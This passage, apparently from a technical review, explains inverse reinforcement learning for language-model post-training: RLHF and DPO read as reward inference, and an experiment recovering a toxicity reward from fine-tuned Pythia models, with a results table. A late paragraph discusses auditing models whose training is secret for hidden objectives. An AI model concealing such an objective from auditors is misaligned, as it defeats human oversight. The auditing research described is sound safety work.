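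Most methods also learn a fixed limit, while the right limit often depends on the conditions. The survey's example is merging onto a motorway, where a short gap is acceptable in slow, dense traffic but dangerous at high speed or in bad weather. A gap learned on dry days would be too short on a wet road. In heavy traffic, one car's movements also affect whether its neighbours can keep their own distance, and a method that treats the other cars as just part of the environment will not account for this.

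### What an environment means for text

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe how a language model's output fits the same framework. The state is the text so far, starting with the user's prompt. The action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The dynamics append that token to the text, so they are known exactly and involve no chance, and the reward is the only part of the framework that is missing.

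These dynamics are the same for every prompt, so nobody can vary them to expose a wrong reward. For complete answers, though, potential shaping does little harm. Suppose the model behaves like an entropy-regularised expert without discounting. Adding up the formula of Cao and colleagues over all the tokens of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ makes the intermediate values cancel, leaving

$$R(x,y)=\tau\log\pi(y|x)+V(x).$$

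The only unknown, $V(x)$, is the same for every answer to that prompt. How the reward is divided among the tokens and how answers to different prompts compare both remain ambiguous.

When the model works as an agent and runs a program or waits for a person to reply, the next state also includes the program's output or the person's reply, so the dynamics are again unknown.

Sun and van der Schaar interpret the main methods for training language models after the initial text prediction stage in these terms. They treat fine-tuning on example answers as behaviour cloning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. They count this as inverse reinforcement learning because it infers an objective from human behaviour, although it uses comparisons rather than demonstrations. Direct preference optimisation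 needs no separate reward model because $V(x)$ cancels from the relation above when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Other methods use a discriminator to learn a reward from example answers, much as AIRL does.

People also disagree about what makes a good answer. One method in the review finds the main directions in which preferred answers differ from rejected ones and builds a separate reward for each direction. Like the low-rank method of Tran and colleagues, it describes many people's tastes with a few shared patterns.

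The review also warns that a model's improvement after training on a reward does not prove that the reward is correct. In mathematics, even spurious rewards have substantially improved some models, apparently because they learned a more useful answer format during training.

### Recovering the reward behind a fine-tuned model

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to infer what a language model had been trained to do from its output. They used two Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, both tiny by current standards. They used RLHF with a known reward to make each model's output less toxic, then treated its non-toxic outputs as expert demonstrations and toxic outputs from before this training as bad examples. The learned reward was a weighted sum of the model's internal features, and a mistake that favoured a toxic text counted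 double. In the main experiments, the learned reward classified 84% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

They then fine-tuned models with the recovered rewards and tested them on RealToxicityPrompts, a separate set of prompts. The table shows the probability of toxic output.

| Fine-tuning | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.4% | 23.7% |
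| Original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Reward recovered from a badly tuned model | 16.5% | 23.6% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked about as well as the original. A badly recovered reward failed, which suggests that the reward's content mattered. The larger model is a weaker test because even the original reward barely changed it. Both tests measured transfer to new prompts about the same trait, with models of the same size.

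Many different rewards fitted equally well. Among the 60 versions saved during training of the 70M model, Joselowitz and colleagues highlight eight that separated toxic from non-toxic text with similar success but differed in how much they punished toxic text or rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers see this variety as an advantage because users can choose the version that suits their application. Some of the differences, such as an added constant, are harmless, but others could matter if they change how the reward ranks mildly toxic answers.

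Joselowitz and colleagues hope to use the method to audit models whose training is secret. But their learner received examples already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, which identified the relevant property in advance. For an unknown model, they advise choosing prompts that capture the property of interest, but an auditor who doesn't suspect a particular hidden objective would not know which prompts to choose.

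Liu and colleagues list inferring constraints for language models as an open problem. They suggest learning the constraints from observed text, without asking people to compare answers. Learning shared constraints requires varied demonstrations, which could come from careful writers' answers to many unrelated requests, since a rule such as protecting private information should hold for every request.
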